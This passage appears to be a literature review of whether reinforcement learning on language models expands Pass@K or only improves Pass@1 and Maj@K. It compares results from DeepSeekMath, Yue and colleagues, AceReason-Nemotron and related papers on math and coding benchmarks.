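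The last two rows of the table cast some doubt on that conclusion. The model with light SFT also improved with PPO, from 76% to 80%. On more than 1,000 test questions, a four-point gain is more than chance would usually produce, although another training run might have given a different figure. The 13B model's Pass@96 rose from 84% to 85% with sparse PPO and to 88% with expert iteration, but fell to 81% with dense PPO.

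Havrilla and colleagues also tried replacing the answer check with a learned reward model. With sparse PPO, this changed Pass@96 from 77% to 79% for the 7B model and from 85% to 83% for the 13B model. DeepSeekMath's learned reward model alone therefore probably doesn't explain its flat Pass@K.

The starting point mattered far more than the reward. Without SFT, the 13B model had a Pass@96 of 27% when its prompt included two worked examples. Sparse PPO raised that to 83%, close to the 84% from SFT alone. The same kind of training can therefore appear to expand what a model can solve greatly or hardly at all, depending on whether SFT came first.

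### Two citations from 2024

DeepSeek itself discussed the finding in August 2024, in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The team, which included *DeepSeekMath*'s first author, Zhihong Shao, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They started from DeepSeekMath's Base model, trained it further on formal mathematics, fine-tuned it on proofs and then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for proofs that Lean accepted and 0 for all others.

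They found that reinforcement learning raised Pass@K at every K they tested. They contrasted this result with DeepSeekMath's and called the improvement "a genuine enhancement of fundamental capabilities" in formal theorem proving.

The gains at K = 128 are small for such a strong phrase. With prompts that ask for reasoning before each proof step, Pass@128 rose from 50.4% to 51.6% on miniF2F, a set of high-school problems, and from 15.9% to 18.2% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate ones. That is about three more theorems proved out of 244 on miniF2F and four more out of 186 on ProofNet. Results varied by only about half a point when sampling was repeated, so at least the ProofNet gain is probably real for these theorems, though it is less clear whether it would hold for others. By comparison, SFT had raised Pass@128 on miniF2F by about 20 points.

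On the other hand, Lean rejects a proof that reaches the right conclusion through a faulty argument, so lucky answers can't inflate these figures as they can on GSM8K and MATH. The training also differed from DeepSeekMath's in a way that might have helped. Xin and colleagues kept only about 4,500 theorems, which the SFT model could prove in some attempts but not reliably, so that most groups would contain both successes and failures. But the reward, the choice of problems and the type of task all changed at once, so we can't tell which made the difference.

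*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (September 2024) cites DeepSeekMath as consistent with its own result. The researchers trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters to solve problems by writing and running Python code. After SFT, they used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question. For Google's Gemma-1.1 7B, accuracy on MATH rose from 46.1% to 51.2%, nearly the same gain as DeepSeekMath reported. They sampled at temperature 0.7, as Shao and colleagues had, and found that with more than 16 attempts, the models did about equally well on GSM8K and MATH before and after DPO.

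This is useful evidence because the algorithm was different and a program judged the solutions mainly by their final answers, so a faulty reward model can't explain the flat Pass@K here. Shao and colleagues' other explanation, too narrow a choice of questions, remains possible because the training questions overlapped with those used for SFT, and 30 samples per question were enough to find a correct solution to 92.5% of them.

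### Training from base models

In early 2025, many researchers began to skip SFT and apply reinforcement learning directly to base models, as DeepSeek had done in *DeepSeek-R1*. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with ten models, using GRPO, about 8,000 questions per model and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In the first version of their paper, they reported that Pass@K rose by 10 to 30 points, "in contrast to the observation" by Shao and colleagues. They took this as strong evidence that the training did more than rerank responses.

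In their detailed example, Mistral-Small-24B trained for 100 iterations did about as well with one attempt as its base model did with 16 attempts. The gap between its Pass@1 and Pass@8 also widened during training. If training had only made the model more consistent on questions it could already solve, the gap should have narrowed.

However, Zeng and colleagues did not repeat DeepSeekMath's comparison, which began after SFT. One of their ten models was DeepSeekMath's Base model, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28.4% to 78.5% with reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues had measured 64.2% for the same model with worked examples in its prompt. So up to 36 of the 50 points gained could come from learning to respond properly to questions without examples. The trained model still scored below Instruct's 82.9%.

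Yue and colleagues then tested some of the models that Zeng's group had released, sampling far more answers per question (up to 1,024). They used six mathematics benchmarks to compare Llama and Qwen models before and after training. The trained models scored higher at small K, but the base models caught up at K in the tens or hundreds and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at K = 128.

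The two sets of results are partly compatible, since gains at K = 8 can disappear at K = 128. But Zeng and colleagues report that the gap persisted at their higher values of K, and Yue and colleagues didn't test the Mistral model. The two groups also sampled at different temperatures, 1.0 for Zeng and colleagues and 0.6 for Yue and colleagues.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, which shows the change over time. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a set of competition math problems, and held back 821 others for testing.

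| Training steps | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@256, training questions | Pass@1, held-back questions | Pass@256, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the result looks like DeepSeekMath's, with much higher accuracy and almost the same Pass@256. Pass@256 fell clearly only later, when further training lowered it by more than four points and raised Pass@1 on held-out questions by only about three points. Pass@K may therefore stay flat early in training and fall later. The length of DeepSeekMath's run is unknown, so it is unclear whether its Pass@K would have fallen with more training.

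The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave a Pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the held-back questions. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of eight raised Pass@128 slightly. Adding a KL penalty lowered it considerably, although penalizing movement away from the starting model might be expected to preserve that model's abilities.

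Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model could already produce all the reasoning paths that the trained model uses. The evidence for this is weaker. They had each model write 16 solutions to each of two competition problems, and found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the more likely of its own. This supports the claim for those two problems but can't establish it for every problem the trained model solves.

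They also found that training on another model's solutions can raise Pass@K. A 7B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every K. This suggests that learning only from its own attempts, rather than its size, stops a model's Pass@K from rising.

### How citation changed the claim

By May 2025, researchers were citing DeepSeekMath and Yue and colleagues together for the same claim. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) summarises both as suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly improves Pass@1 over an SFT model, without much effect on Pass@K. This summary fairly describes a common pattern but leaves out several differences.

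| Source | Starting model | What rose | Pass@K at large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | after SFT | Maj@K | not higher |
| *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* | after SFT | Pass@K at small K | about equal |
| Yue and colleagues | mostly base models | Pass@1 | lower |
| *AceReason-Nemotron*, summarising earlier work | after SFT | Pass@1 | little changed |

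The move from Instruct to base models matters most because SFT may already have taught an Instruct model whatever reinforcement learning could have. A base model has had no SFT, so finding that reinforcement learning adds nothing to it is more surprising and is stronger evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

Describing DeepSeekMath's result in terms of Pass@1 instead of Maj@K loses information. Pass@1 can rise just because a model becomes more reliable on questions where the right answer already wins the vote. A rise in Maj@K means that the right answer now wins votes it used to lose, or at least wins close votes more often.

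DeepSeekMath's rewards came from a neural network, but Yue and colleagues list it among examples of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes it look like an earlier test of exactly the same method. The difference probably matters little for Pass@K, because Havrilla and colleagues got similar results with both kinds of reward.

Finally, the claim that reinforcement learning did not improve Pass@K became a claim that it reduced Pass@K. Yue and colleagues found that reduction. DeepSeekMath is not good evidence for it, because its Pass@K curves before and after reinforcement learning are too close at large K to show a clear loss.

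### Does counting only sound reasoning change the result?

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) credit Shao and colleagues with noticing the phenomenon first but dispute what it means. They argue that Pass@K counts right answers that base models reach through wrong reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a question as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a sound chain of thought (CoT), meaning its written reasoning. They found that reinforcement learning did raise CoT-Pass@K.

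Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K can differ a lot. Suppose a model gets a question right in 5% of attempts both before and after training, but the share of its right answers with sound reasoning rises from 10% to 100%. Pass@64 stays at 96%, while CoT-Pass@64 rises from 27% to 96%.

It is less certain how often this happens. The solutions that Yue and colleagues checked by hand give no sign that the base model relied more on luck, though few of them were for hard problems. Checking thousands of solutions requires another model as judge, and at large K even a good judge's occasional errors can distort the results. If the judge accepts 2% of unsound solutions, a question with 100 lucky answers and no sound solution has an 87% chance of counting as solved.

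### Tests in which Pass@K rose

Programming avoids most of this problem, since a program that passes a good set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. *AceReason-Nemotron* started from models of 7 and 14 billion parameters trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their Pass@K on LiveCodeBench by about ten points, and the advantage held from K = 8 to K = 64. Pass@K also rose on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

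This result directly challenges the view that DeepSeekMath's finding holds generally, because the training again came after SFT. The benchmark cannot explain the difference, because Yue and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench and found the starting model slightly ahead. The better result must therefore come from another difference, such as the starting model or the training recipe.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) repeated the test from a stronger SFT model and up to K = 128. On AIME 2025, the gain shrank from 8.3 points at K = 8 to 1.2 points at K = 128. On the newest version of LiveCodeBench, it was still five points at K = 128. The paper attributes the shrinkage on AIME to the small range of possible answers, which are whole numbers below 1,000. That can't be the whole explanation, because 128 blind guesses would find the right number only 12% of the time. The AIME result also fits the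 pattern Yue and colleagues describe, in which the starting model gradually catches up as K grows. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 1.2 points amounts to less than one problem.

*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) looked for conditions under which reinforcement learning raises coverage (Pass@K). In its mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solution steps. The researchers then built an artificial problem-solving task in which they could control what a model had learned beforehand. Coverage rose more when they removed misleading context that encouraged the model to rely on chance associations. When coverage was rising even slightly, a larger and more varied set of training questions greatly increased the gain, but coverage still stopped rising before it reached 100%. This supports Shao and colleagues'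 suspicion that their narrow choice of questions held Pass@K back, but evidence from an artificial task can't confirm it for DeepSeekMath.

Changing the algorithm may also help. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) compares GRPO with RAPO, a variant designed to make models explore more. On AIME 2025, a 7B base model overtook its GRPO-trained version as K grew, as in the tests by Yue and colleagues. RAPO reached a Pass@1024 of 80.0% and GRPO reached 65.7%, a difference of about four problems out of 30. On AIME 2024, the difference was about two problems. For a 3B model, RAPO led by six percentage points on AIME 2025 and half a point on AIME 2024.

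AIME is a poor test at such a large K, however. A program that picked 1,024 answers at random would find the right one about 64% of the time, which is close to GRPO's score. RAPO's lead may well be real, because language models don't guess evenly across the possible answers and both methods had the same number of tries. But a test on proofs or programs would show much more clearly whether the model had learned to solve new problems.
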